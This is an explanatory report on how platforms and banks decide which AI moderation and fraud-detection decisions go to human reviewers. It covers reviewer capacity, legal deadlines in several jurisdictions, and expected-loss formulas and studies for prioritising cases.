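# Human review queues for AI decisions in content moderation and fraud detection

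## Why most AI decisions are never checked by a person

A human review queue is a set of AI decisions waiting for a person to check them, with a rule for which one comes next. Social media platforms keep such queues for posts that may break their rules. Banks keep them for payments that may be fraudulent and for account activity that may be money laundering. In both cases, a model scores every item by how likely it is to be a violation or a fraud. Software acts on most of those scores automatically, and staff handle the small remainder.

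Suppose a platform's models score 2,000,000 items a day. They flag 20,000 of these, or 1%, for human review, and the software decides the other 1,980,000 alone. The platform has forty reviewers, each with six productive hours a day, and a case takes two minutes on average. Each reviewer can therefore decide 180 cases a day, and all forty can decide 7,200. This reviewer capacity, the number of cases the available staff can decide in a given period, covers 36% of the flagged cases and 0.36% of all items. The remaining 12,800 flagged cases join a backlog each day, which reaches 64,000 after five days, or nearly nine days' work, unless some cases expire. An expired case leaves the queue undecided at a deadline and receives a default outcome, such as the post staying up.

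A company could hire the 112 reviewers needed to check every flagged case, but checking every item would take 11,112 reviewers, most of whom would spend their time on harmless posts.

Even the 7,200 is closer to a maximum than to an average. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator that Facebook built to plan its review operation. It notes that reviewers' productive hours often fall short of their hours at work, that a case can take a few seconds or many minutes, and that reviewers may only take cases for which they have the skills. For example, a reviewer who reads Polish but not Portuguese can't help with a Portuguese backlog.

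Real operations show similar proportions. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to the trade publication Social Media Today, which cited the company's disclosure under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. If they had reviewed every removal, each would have handled about 154 a day, weekends included. At two minutes per removal, that is more than five hours of work a day. Checking every decision would take far longer, because TikTok's systems scored many more uploads than the company removed.

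Nordea's *Monitoring customers and transactions* reports that the bank monitored more than 3.6 billion transactions in 2024 and has more than 3,400 employees who work solely on preventing financial crime. That is roughly 2,900 transactions per employee per calendar day, and not all of those employees review alerts, the cases that a model or rule has flagged.

Cost is the main reason why banks do not hire enough analysts to check every transaction. According to Bank of Ireland's *Artificial Intelligence*, the bank's models assessed about a billion card transactions in 2025 and prevented €9.7 million of fraud, or about one cent per transaction. If an analyst costs €30 an hour and each check takes two minutes, a check costs €1, so checking every transaction by hand would have cost about a hundred times what the models saved.

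Published figures of this kind deserve some caution. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports of eight large platforms with the 630.27 million individual moderation records they filed in an EU database for the second half of 2025. It found faults in the data of all eight, and some platforms' reports contrasted with their database records. The 94.1% figure probably has the right order of magnitude but may not be accurate to the decimal.

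### A post, from score to outcome

Suppose someone comments on a classmate's photograph, and a model scores the comment 0.62 for bullying. If the model is calibrated, about 62 of every 100 comments with that score break the bullying rule. Many models rank posts in a sensible order but aren't calibrated, so a platform has to correct their scores before it can read them as probabilities.

The platform then sets score thresholds that determine how each post is handled. Suppose it automatically removes posts that score 0.95 or higher, leaves up those below 0.40, and sends the rest to a person. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describe using two fixed thresholds as existing practice and criticise it for, among other things, ignoring how full the queue is.

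Both automatic routes produce errors. A false positive is a harmless case that the system removes or flags as a violation. A false negative is a violation that the system lets through. If the scores are calibrated, the platform can estimate how often each occurs. One in twenty posts removed at a score of exactly 0.95 is harmless, and one in ten posts left up at a score of 0.10 breaks the rules.

Even a small error rate produces many mistakes when software makes millions of decisions. TikTok removed about 112 million videos, comments, advertisements and other items in the EU in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them automatically, according to Social Media Today. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that, by TikTok's account, 97.6% of the automated decisions later proved accurate. If the other 2.4% were mistakes, TikTok's software wrongly removed about 2.5 million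 items.

The comment's score of 0.62 falls between the thresholds, so the software opens a case and queues it with others of the same language, region and suspected violation. Bullying is the standard example of a violation that needs human review. Meta's *How review teams work* explains that applying the bullying policy depends on understanding personal relationships, so uncertain cases go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can escalate them to specialists. Makhijani and colleagues report that a Facebook reviewer can find a post benign, pass it to another reviewer or take action against it. In the invented case, a reviewer opens the comment at one o'clock, reads the thread, finds two friends teasing each other and leaves the comment up. The turnaround time, measured from entering the queue to the decision, is four hours.

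If the model had scored the comment 0.20, the software would have cleared it, and only a report from another user could have brought it back for review. At Facebook, each report opened a separate case, even when two users flagged the same post at different times. But a report does not guarantee human review. Meta says it decides automatically whether to act on a report when its technology can analyse the reported content.

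If the score had been 0.97, the software would have removed the comment immediately, and its author could have appealed. An appeal can be the first time a person reviews the decision. In the EU, the author can also go to a dispute body outside the company. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases over one period and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. This suggests that the platform's decision is a poor predictor of the final outcome in contested cases, but 52% is not the error rate for moderation as a whole, because people mostly contest decisions they believe are wrong.

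### A payment, and the shorter clock

Suppose a bank customer orders a transfer of €1,900 to someone she has never paid before. The bank's model scores the transfer before the money leaves. A low score releases it, a very high score blocks it, and a score in between holds it until an analyst has reviewed it and perhaps called the customer. The routes are the same as for the comment, but the timing is different.

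A harmful post does its harm as people view it. If it would get 10,000 views in total and 6,000 of them come in the first four hours, a reviewer who removes it after four hours still prevents 4,000. An instant transfer arrives within seconds, and the recipient can move the money on before the victim notices. After that, a correct decision by the analyst may recover nothing. The bank also cannot hold 1% of all payments for four hours, because most of these customers are honest and are waiting to pay a deposit or a garage. So the model has to decide more cases on its own, or the bank has to build in a delay. Revolut's *Consumer Security and Financial Crime Report FY25* describes a setting that holds transfers above a chosen limit for an hour, with a second biometric check, when the customer is away from trusted places. Revolut, an app-based bank, presents it as a defence against muggers who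 force people to send money, but an hour is also long enough for an analyst to look at a case.

Authorised fraud, in which a criminal deceives the customer into making a payment, is harder to review than unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal uses somebody else's card or account. If an analyst asks the customer whether she ordered the transfer, she will truthfully say that she did. Revolut found that authorised fraud made up about 40% of cases in 2025 and unauthorised fraud about 60%, but the average loss from authorised fraud was 13 times as large. On those figures, authorised fraud accounts for roughly 90% of the money lost.

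Banks also receive fraud reports from customers, usually after the loss. By then it is too late to stop the payment, but the bank can use the report to find the receiving account and learn that its model was wrong. Revolut acknowledges that some fraud goes unreported, and a bank may never learn of those false negatives. A customer whose genuine payment the bank has blocked needs the decision reversed, like an author appealing a moderation decision, but she may need it while she is waiting at a till.

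### Money laundering, where review often follows the payment

Banks look for laundered money in a different way. HSBC's *Technology* distinguishes screening, which checks live transactions against watchlists, from monitoring, which looks for departures from a customer's usual pattern of activity. Because a pattern takes time to form, the payments have often gone through by the time monitoring raises an alert. The investigator then decides whether the activity is suspicious, which the bank would have to report to the authorities, rather than whether to let a transfer pass. At Nordea, an alert leads to an investigation and, where warranted, a report. The bank also considers whether to end the relationship with the customer.

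Few transactions lead to a suspicious activity report. In 2025, HSBC monitored about 980 million transactions a month and filed nearly 137,000 reports over the year, or about one for every 86,000 transactions. This ratio is rough because a single report can cover many transactions.

A late review is more useful here than in payment fraud, because the duty to report continues after the payment has gone through. *Integrity Supervision in Focus 2026* (2026), a yearly publication of the Dutch central bank (DNB), links a rise in banks' notifications about cash partly to transactions from previous years that banks had wrongly failed to report. A bank can still file the report years later, but by then the authorities have little chance of stopping the money.

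Until 2020, most global banks used large monitoring systems with fixed rules, according to a case study in *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the territory's banks. These systems produced many false positives that staff had to investigate by hand. A false positive at a bank takes up an investigator's time and may lead to unwelcome questions for a customer, while on a platform it may lead to the removal of somebody's post. Hong Kong's banks now use AI, or plan to, to detect risk, sort alerts and help investigate them. A model may therefore have raised an alert, placed it in the queue and prepared part of the file before an investigator opens it.

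### What the review is for

Human review corrects individual decisions and also produces labels, which are examples with known answers that the model learns from. Meta says it uses every decision its reviewers make this way. Lykouris and Weng point out that only the posts the system sends to people get labeled. If the model wrongly clears a new kind of abuse, nobody labels it, and the model keeps clearing it until users complain or someone deliberately checks cleared posts.

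Through review, the author of a removed post or the holder of a blocked account can also supply facts that the model never had. Having a person consider those facts has some value even when the decision stands.

These purposes compete for the same reviewers' hours but require different cases. Correction needs high-stakes cases where the model is unsure, while labelling needs cases the model knows little about, including some it cleared with confidence. Anyone who appeals is owed a hearing, however trivial the post. If reviewers at the invented platform give 700 of their 7,200 daily decisions to appeals and 500 to labelling, 6,000 remain for flagged cases, and the share of flagged cases they review drops from 36% to 30%.

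### From arrival order to ranking

Facebook's early review system relied on users to report posts, which staff then reviewed. *How We Review Content* (2020), by the Facebook directors King and Gotimer, described the system that replaced it. The company's AI ranked user-reported and machine-detected posts together by how harmful they were likely to be, rather than simply in chronological order, using a formula that weighed severity, spread and the likelihood of a violation. When the system was nearly certain that a post broke the rules, it could remove the post without a reviewer.

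Meta later said that under the old practice, reviewers had spent the vast majority of their time on user reports, many of them about minor or plainly acceptable posts, and that many of the resulting decisions were of little use for training the models. Reviewing posts in the order they arrive also causes delays. With a backlog of 64,000 and a capacity of 7,200 a day, a newly reported post waits nearly nine days for review. By then, most people who were going to see it have seen it.

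King and Gotimer acknowledged that, under ranking, reviewers would be less likely to look at lower-severity reports about posts that few people see or share. Meta has since begun to test more advanced AI for enforcement itself, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). When reviewers take reported posts in order of arrival, they eventually reach every one. A ranked queue on the invented platform leaves the 12,800 lowest-ranked flagged cases unread each day, and these will tend to be the same kinds of cases as long as the formula stays the same.

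## Legal deadlines and decisions that a person must make

The law sets deadlines for some cases and, for a few, requires a person to take part in the decision. Platforms and banks must set aside reviewers' hours for these cases first and can allot only the remaining hours by risk.

### Removing content on time

The EU's shortest deadline for removing content is one hour. Under its 2021 regulation on terrorist content, an authority in any member state can order a platform to remove a post across the EU within an hour of receiving the order. The authority has already judged the post, so staff only need to find it and check that the order is complete. If the order has an obvious error or doesn't identify the post, the platform asks for clarification, and the hour starts when the answer arrives. The hour also starts late if something outside the platform's control, such as a technical failure,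 prevents the removal. A full review queue probably wouldn't count as such an obstacle, because the platform decides how many people it employs. Penalties for systematic breaches can reach 4% of turnover, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU rules to fight terrorist content online*.

Under the regulation's preamble, platforms exposed to terrorist content should be reachable at any time. Staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees, even if no order arrives. These employees can review other cases while they wait.

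In February 2026, India shortened the deadlines in its IT Rules for online intermediaries. Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to remove content after a court order or government notice. When a user complains about intimate images of themselves, including faked ones, platforms have two hours, down from 24. The two-hour limit is harder on reviewers because nobody has checked the complaint before it reaches them. A platform that misses either deadline risks losing its legal immunity for what users post.

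The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* gives platforms 48 hours from receiving a valid request to remove intimate images, including fakes, published without the consent of the person shown. A valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a short statement that the person believes in good faith that she did not consent. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies within the same 48 hours. The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency, wrote to 15 large companies and began enforcing the duty the following week, on 19 May 2026. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains where victims can complain once the 48 hours have passed. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC warns of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation.

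The Act also protects a platform that removes an image in good faith because it appears unlawful, even if the image later proves lawful. The removal section gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal. The platform therefore has a strong reason to remove an image without reviewing it when a request has waited 47 hours and no reviewer is free. Such a hurried decision harms anyone whose lawful image draws a false request.

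### Notices, trusted flaggers and complaints

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers many more cases but sets no deadline in hours. Article 16 requires platforms to decide users' notices of illegal content in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner. Software may make the decision if the platform tells the person who sent the notice that software was used. The platform must also tell that person what it decided, so it can't let a notice expire undecided, as it can with a model's flag. If a diligent platform could see from the notice, without detailed legal analysis, that the post is illegal, the platform counts as knowing about the post and may lose its protection from liability if it leaves the post up.

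Article 22 requires platforms to give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, which are expert organisations recognised by national authorities, when the notices fall within the flaggers' field of expertise. Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted flaggers under DSA* reports more than 70 of them, including Bank of Ireland and the child-protection organisation Child Focus. Platforms remain responsible for checking whether the content is illegal, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026), so priority doesn't mean automatic removal.

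Article 22 doesn't specify how much priority these notices should get. A platform could read it as putting a trusted flagger's notice about counterfeit handbags before an ordinary user's report of a threat to kill, though a reviewer should see the threat first. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026) cover the technical and organisational measures needed to give the notices priority. The Commission published the draft in May and planned to adopt the final version in the second half of 2026.

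Platforms also have some protection against bad notices. If a trusted flagger sends many inaccurate notices, the platform must report it to the authority, which can suspend its trusted status. If an ordinary user frequently sends manifestly unfounded notices, the platform must warn them and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period.

Article 20 contains the clearest requirement for human involvement. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, about a platform's decision to remove or demote their post, suspend their account, or leave up a post they reported. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, which the platform may not make "solely on the basis of automated means". The word "supervision" is open to some interpretation. A platform could have software draft each answer and a person confirm or change it. A system in which staff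 only monitor the overall error rate would be harder to defend, because the rule applies to the decisions themselves. Micro and small enterprises are generally exempt from the rules on complaints and trusted flaggers.

Even a low complaint rate creates a lot of work. If users had complained about 1% of TikTok's 112 million EU removals in the second half of 2025, the company would have had to involve a person in deciding about 6,100 complaints a day.

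Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, lets platforms set their own targets for the speed and accuracy of review. Under its Online Safety Act codes of practice on illegal content, in force since March 2025, large services and those with several kinds of risk should set these targets. In their policy for prioritising cases, they should consider how widely the content is spreading, how severe the harm could be and how likely the content is to be illegal, including whether a trusted flagger reported it. These factors are similar to those in the ranking formula that Facebook described in 2020. Platforms should also have enough staff to handle surges after outside events and to cover the languages of their UK users. A platform may depart from the codes if it can show that it meets its duties under the Act in another way.

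### How long a bank may hold a payment

Content laws mostly limit how long a platform may wait before removing something, while payment laws limit how long a bank may wait before releasing a payment.

In Brazil, the sender's bank may hold a suspicious transfer on the instant-payment system Pix for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, according to *PixSim*, a paper on a simulator of the system (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026). If the bank has not refused the transfer by then, it settles. If each alert takes six minutes to review, one analyst can decide five within the daytime window. When 60 alerts arrive together during the day at a bank with ten analysts, at least ten of the transfers will settle unreviewed.

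In Brazil, a mistake is hard to undo because the sender's bank cannot reverse a settled transfer. The central bank's recovery scheme returned only about 9% of the value of accepted disputes in 2025. The receiving bank may still block a suspicious credit for up to 72 hours. Under a resolution of 18 September 2026, a customer whom a bank has marked as a suspected fraudster can contest the marking and is entitled to a decision within seven days.

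UK banks normally have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let them wait until the end of the fourth business day if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer and need time to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police. The bank must establish those grounds by the original deadline. If a customer orders a transfer on a Thursday, the bank has until the end of Friday to establish its grounds and can then hold the money until the end of Wednesday. If nobody opens the alert before the weekend, the bank may lose the extension, unless the model's output alone is enough to justify the suspicion.

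The EU's instant transfers leave no time for an analyst to review them. Under the Instant Payments Regulation, the money must reach the recipient within ten seconds of the sender's bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. Euro-area banks have had to offer these transfers since 9 October 2025. If the model flags a transfer as suspicious, the bank has to refuse it. An analyst can speak to the customer before she tries again, but the bank has already refused the first payment without human review. Every false positive is therefore a refused payment, whereas a Brazilian bank would have had half an hour to clear it.

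Money-laundering reports have much longer deadlines. A US bank must file a suspicious activity report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may require one, or within 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. Under the US banking regulators' examination manual, the 30 days start when the bank has reviewed the activity and knows or has reason to suspect that it meets the criteria for a report. An automated alert does not start them by itself. Under this rule alone, a bank could delay the deadline by leaving alerts unopened, so regulators also expect prompt review and have penalised banks that capped the number of alerts or let them pile up.

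### What counts as human involvement

Two general EU laws also affect review queues, but neither requires a person to check every decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Closing someone's bank account would usually qualify, while declining a single card payment often would not. Automated decisions with these effects are still allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud monitoring as an example of what a law may authorise.

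Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. In practice, reviews under Article 22 therefore happen on request, much like appeals. The company normally has one month to respond.

A token review does not satisfy the rule. Under guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The case concerned credit scoring rather than fraud, but a bank whose analysts confirm nearly every account closure within seconds could face the same argument.

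Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. A company can meet these requirements without having a person approve each output.

Most of the systems in this field fall outside that duty. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but excepts AI used to detect financial fraud. It doesn't list content moderation or a bank's own monitoring for money laundering. A bank that reused its fraud score to decide who gets a loan would be assessing creditworthiness, which is on the list. The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products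 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### What remains to allot by risk

Suppose the invented platform, with its 7,200 reviews a day, receives 700 complaints, 450 requests to remove intimate images, 300 notices from trusted flaggers and 50 government orders. It gives all 1,500 to reviewers, which leaves 5,700 reviews to assign by risk. If these mandatory cases are separate from the 20,000 that the models flag, the platform can review 28.5% of the flagged cases instead of 36%. Setting aside another 500 reviews for labelling lowers this to 26%.

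The subtraction works only if mandatory cases take as long as the others. In general, the number of discretionary reviews is

D = (M − Σ nᵢtᵢ) / t

where M is the reviewers' total minutes, nᵢ is the number of mandatory cases of type i, tᵢ is the minutes each of them takes, and t is the minutes an ordinary case takes. The platform has 14,400 minutes a day. If a mandatory case takes four minutes because the reviewer has to read a complaint or check a signature, the 1,500 cases use 6,000 minutes. The remaining 8,400 minutes are enough for 4,200 ordinary cases, or 21% of those flagged.

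The law requires a person to handle only the 700 complaints. The platform chooses to have people review the other 800. Software could handle those and free up reviewers' time, but it would remove some lawful images and act on some faulty orders that a reviewer would have caught.

| Duty | Clock | What starts it | What happens if it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist-content order | 1 hour | Receipt of a complete order | Penalties, up to 4% of turnover for systematic breaches |
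| India: court order or government notice | 3 hours | Receipt of the order or notice | Platform may lose immunity for users' posts |
| India: complaint about intimate images | 2 hours | Receipt of the complaint | Platform may lose immunity for users' posts |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | 48 hours | Receipt of a valid request | Civil penalties of $53,088 per violation |
| EU notice of illegal content | No fixed time; trusted flaggers have priority | Receipt of the notice | Possible liability for the post; fines |
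| EU complaint about a moderation decision | No fixed time; staff must be involved | Receipt of the complaint | Fines; the user can go to a dispute body or court |
| Ofcom's codes on illegal content | The platform's own targets | Set by the platform's policy | Possible investigation and fines under the Act |
| Brazil: hold on a Pix transfer | 30 minutes by day, 60 at night | Start of the hold | The transfer settles |
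| UK: delay for suspected fraud | End of the fourth business day | Receipt of the payment order | Bank must already have paid or refused |
| EU instant transfer | 10 seconds | Receipt of the payment order | Bank is in breach unless it has paid or refused |
| US suspicious activity report | 30 days, or 60 without a suspect | Detection of facts that may require a report | Report is late; possible penalties |
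| GDPR request for human intervention | 1 month, extendable by 2 | Receipt of the request | Complaint to the data-protection authority; possible fine |

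## Choosing which decisions go to a reviewer

After its mandatory cases, the hypothetical platform has 4,200 reviews a day left for the posts its models flag. It should use them on the posts where the software's decision would do the most harm on average, which it can work out from each post's score.

### The expected loss of an automatic decision

Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rules, a the cost of leaving up a post that breaks them, and b the cost of removing one that doesn't. If the software leaves the post up, the expected loss is p·a. If it removes the post, the expected loss is (1 − p)·b. The software should take the cheaper option, so the expected loss of the best automatic decision is

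L = min(p·a, (1 − p)·b)

Leaving the post up and removing it have the same expected loss at p = b/(a + b). The software should leave the post up below that point and remove it above that point.

A reviewer who never made mistakes would reduce this loss to zero, so a review is worthwhile when L is greater than c, the price of a review. This happens when p is between c/a and 1 − c/b, the platform's two thresholds.

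Suppose a missed violation carries a penalty of 10 points and a wrongful removal carries 4. Without human review, the software should start removing posts when the estimated probability of a violation reaches 4/14, or about 0.29. If each review adds a penalty of 1 point, people should review posts with probabilities between 0.10 and 0.75. At 2 points per review, that range narrows to 0.20 to 0.50. At about 2.86 points, the range disappears and the software decides every case.

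| Score | Best automatic decision | Expected loss | Review at price 1? | Review at price 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Leave up | 0.50 | No | No |
| 0.15 | Leave up | 1.50 | Yes | No |
| 0.30 | Remove | 2.80 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.62 | Remove | 1.52 | Yes | No |
| 0.90 | Remove | 0.40 | No | No |

The comment that scored 0.62 for bullying goes to a reviewer at the lower review price, but at the higher price the software removes it, even though it is a harmless joke between two friends.

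When reviewers have time to spare, c is their pay for the minutes a review takes. When they don't, each review displaces another, and c is the loss the displaced review would have prevented. In that case, the platform can find c by sorting the day's posts by L and counting down to the 4,200th. If that post has an expected loss of 1.8 points, c is 1.8. If a quarter of the reviewers are ill, the count stops higher up the list and c rises. The platform can also raise c during the day as the queue grows.

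The same formulas show what costs a platform's existing thresholds imply. The hypothetical platform originally left up posts that scored below 0.40 and removed those that scored 0.95 or higher. If both thresholds assume the same review cost c, then c = 0.40a and c = 0.05b, so b is eight times a. This means the platform has been treating a wrongful removal as eight times as bad as a missed violation, though perhaps no one chose that ratio deliberately.

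### When reviewers make mistakes

If reviewers get a share e of cases wrong, a review still leaves an expected loss of e·(p·a + (1 − p)·b). With a 10% error rate, this loss is 0.77 points for the comment at 0.62. The review then prevents only 0.75 of the original 1.52 points, which is less than its price of 1 point. At that price, the review band narrows from 0.10–0.75 to about 0.15–0.57. At a price of 2, no post is worth reviewing once reviewers are wrong 15% of the time.

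*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) adds a similar term for reviewer error. In the paper's tests, sending cases to people saved money as long as reviewers' error rate stayed below 18%. That limit depends on the paper's cost assumptions, including that a missed case costs ten times as much as a false alarm.

A single error rate also hides large differences between cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of sending uncertain cases to people to work by Chow in 1970. It also describes a later objection, that cases which confuse the model may confuse the reviewer just as much. Suppose a sarcastic post scores 0.50 and reviewers judge such posts correctly only 55% of the time. With the costs above, the automatic decision has an expected loss of 2 points, and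 a review raises it to 3.15. Reviewing a video that scores 0.70 saves about 1 point if reviewers get such videos right 98% of the time, even though its score makes it look less urgent.

Learning-to-defer methods train a model to predict whether the software or a person would do better on each case. Leitão and colleagues, some of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, point out that these methods need a human decision on every training case, which is difficult to get. In their example, a team of fraud analysts sees perhaps 5% of purchases, and these are the hardest ones rather than a random selection. The methods also tend to ignore how many cases each person can handle, so if one analyst were better than everyone else at everything, they would assign her every case.

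Some posts are hard to judge because people disagree about the right answer. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, had five copies of a language model judge 1,000 comments, with each copy told to emphasise a different concern, such as harm, free expression or the law. They measured how far the copies agreed and how similar their explanations were. The combined signal had an AUROC of 0.72, meaning it ranked a highly disputed comment above a less disputed one 72% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and simpler signals that needed no training on human disagreement reached 61% to 68%.

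Predicting that human annotators will disagree is different from predicting that the model is wrong. If five reviewers would split three to two over a comment, sending it to one of them makes the outcome depend on who happens to be free. The platform may do better to ask several reviewers or clarify the rule.

A reviewer may also recognise a mistake without being able to correct it. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate review value by multiplying the probability of an error by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could fix it, then dividing by the cost of the review. They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value found almost the same number of wrong answers, but about 43 of those found by risk were fixable,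 compared with 102 for review value.

However, review-value ranking left more of the severe errors unreviewed, and it never selected answers that overstated the scope of a claim, because these were hard to repair. The researchers also created the errors themselves and assumed how fixable each type was. The formula would need even more care in moderation, because a reviewer who can't settle a threat of violence can still escalate it.

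### Uncertain cases, high scores or expected loss

Suppose an analyst has time to check only one of three waiting payments. One is for €30 with a fraud score of 0.90, one is for €200 with a score of 0.50, and one is for €5,000 with a score of 0.06. She would check the €30 payment if she chose the highest score, or the €200 payment if she chose the most uncertain case. But if the bank releases whatever she doesn't check, the expected losses are €27, €100 and €300, so she should check the €5,000 payment, even though it is probably legitimate.

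Reviewing the highest-scoring cases first makes sense when software cannot act alone and the stakes are similar across cases. The loss from skipping a case is then p·a at every score, so skipping a case at 0.99 loses more than skipping one at 0.50. Monitoring for money laundering is often like this, because an alert that nobody investigates leads to no report. *The fraud loss for selecting the model complexity in fraud detection* (2021) formalises this approach by defining the loss as the number of honest cases among the k that investigators can take. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising precision at k, the share of the k cases that are fraudulent. If investigators find 30 frauds in 100 alerts, precision at 100 is 30%. The measure ignores the amounts involved, so thirty frauds of €30 count as much as thirty of €5,000.

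Reviewing the cases with scores near the middle is right when the software can act in both directions, the two kinds of error cost about the same, and the stakes are similar across cases. L is then highest at a score of 0.50. With costs of 10 and 4, it is highest at 0.29, so a platform that centred its review band on 0.50 would send many of the wrong posts to reviewers. Some fraud teams also review the most uncertain cases. In the online-shopping example that Leitão and colleagues use, the model decides most purchases and analysts decide those where it is least confident.

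Ranking by expected loss covers both situations and allows for different amounts, but it needs a usable probability and a cost for every case. For payments, part of the cost is easy to find because the bank knows the amount. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) derives a separate threshold for each transaction from its costs. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) sets alert thresholds from scores and potential losses without exceeding the number of alerts staff can process in a day.

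Multiplying the amount by the score is not quite enough, however. *FraudFox* (2026), a paper on screening orders for fraud, calls this method "straightforward (but wrong)" because it leaves out what an investigation does to honest customers. The paper compares the expected profit from passing an order with the expected profit from investigating it. In a simplified version, the bank should investigate when

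s·d·v > c + (1 − s)·f

where s is the probability of fraud, v the amount, d the share of the amount that a missed fraud would cost, c the cost of the investigation, and f the cost of annoying an honest customer. Suppose an investigation costs €5, annoying a customer costs €10, and a missed fraud costs the full amount. A €40 payment is then worth investigating only above a score of 0.30, while a €1,900 payment is worth it from about 0.008. If the bank ignored the annoyance, it would investigate €40 payments from 0.125 and lose money on many of them.

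If the software can also block payments, the amount matters less in choosing which payments to review. Suppose a wrongful block costs €20. The software would block a €5,000 payment with a fraud score of 0.06, because blocking it has an expected cost of €18.80 and allowing it has an expected cost of €300. Blocking a €50,000 payment with the same score would also have an expected cost of €18.80, so the analyst would have no reason to review it first. In practice, wrongly blocking a house deposit does more damage than wrongly blocking a restaurant bill, so the bank should let the cost of a wrongful block rise with the amount too.

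### Testing the policies on moderation

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), at Google and its sister unit Jigsaw, made an early comparison of two policies for choosing which content moderation decisions to review. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, they trained models to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, then let a simulated reviewer correct between 0.1% and 20% of the models' decisions. One policy sent the reviewer the comments with the highest toxicity scores. The other ranked comments by p·(1 − p), where p is the toxicity score, so comments with scores closest to 0.50 came first.

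They called the share of reviewed comments on which the model would have been wrong the review efficiency. The accuracy of the whole system is then

accuracy with review = accuracy of the model + share reviewed × review efficiency

Suppose a model is right 92% of the time and reviewers see 10% of its decisions. If the model is wrong on 40% of those and reviewers correct every error, accuracy rises to 96%. Sending reviewers the comments the model was least certain about, instead of those it scored as most toxic, raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. A model is usually right about the comments it scores highest, so reviewers who read them mostly confirm decisions the software could have made alone. The AUROC of the whole system rose by only about 0.01, but changing which comments went to reviewers still helped more than switching to any of the better models tested.

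The advantage of uncertainty ranking shrank as reviewers took on more comments. When they reviewed a large share, toxicity ranking became more efficient, and this happened at a lower share on a set of news-site comments where only 2.5% were toxic. Uncertainty ranking still performed better overall. In the simulation, the reviewer was always right and the software could remove comments on its own. If only a moderator may remove comments, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest sending reviewers a mixture of toxic and uncertain ones.

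In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of them at the company Zefr, used language models as moderators and trained a small second model to predict when their decisions were wrong. The second model used the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether it had called the evidence or the policy inconclusive. The test assigned a cost to each human review. On English texts moderated by GPT-4o mini, they report a cost of $127 with no human review. A simple confidence threshold sent 339 cases to people and raised the cost to $138, while the trained predictor sent 148 and reduced it to $38.

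The saving is probably much smaller than that. Their formula adds up the cost of reviews and missed errors, but then subtracts the cost of each error a reviewer catches, which counts the benefit of catching it twice. The test set contained 150 errors. Counting each review and missed error once gives a total cost of roughly $123 for the trained predictor and $224 for the confidence threshold. A review cost about 64% as much as an error, so it saved money only if the model had more than a 64% chance of being wrong. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a plain confidence threshold can waste money, but weak evidence that the trained predictor saves much. The researchers had also rebalanced the data, so errors may be rarer in ordinary traffic.

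### Scores that don't match frequencies

The thresholds assume calibrated scores. Suppose only 60% of the posts that score 0.80 break the rules. If each review counts as a loss of 1 point, the software removes all of these posts because 0.80 is above the upper threshold of 0.75. The expected loss from removing each one is 1.6 points, which is more than the 1 point for a review, so people should have reviewed them. A model that is too confident at both ends makes the review band too narrow, and the platform won't notice if it looks only at posts inside the band.

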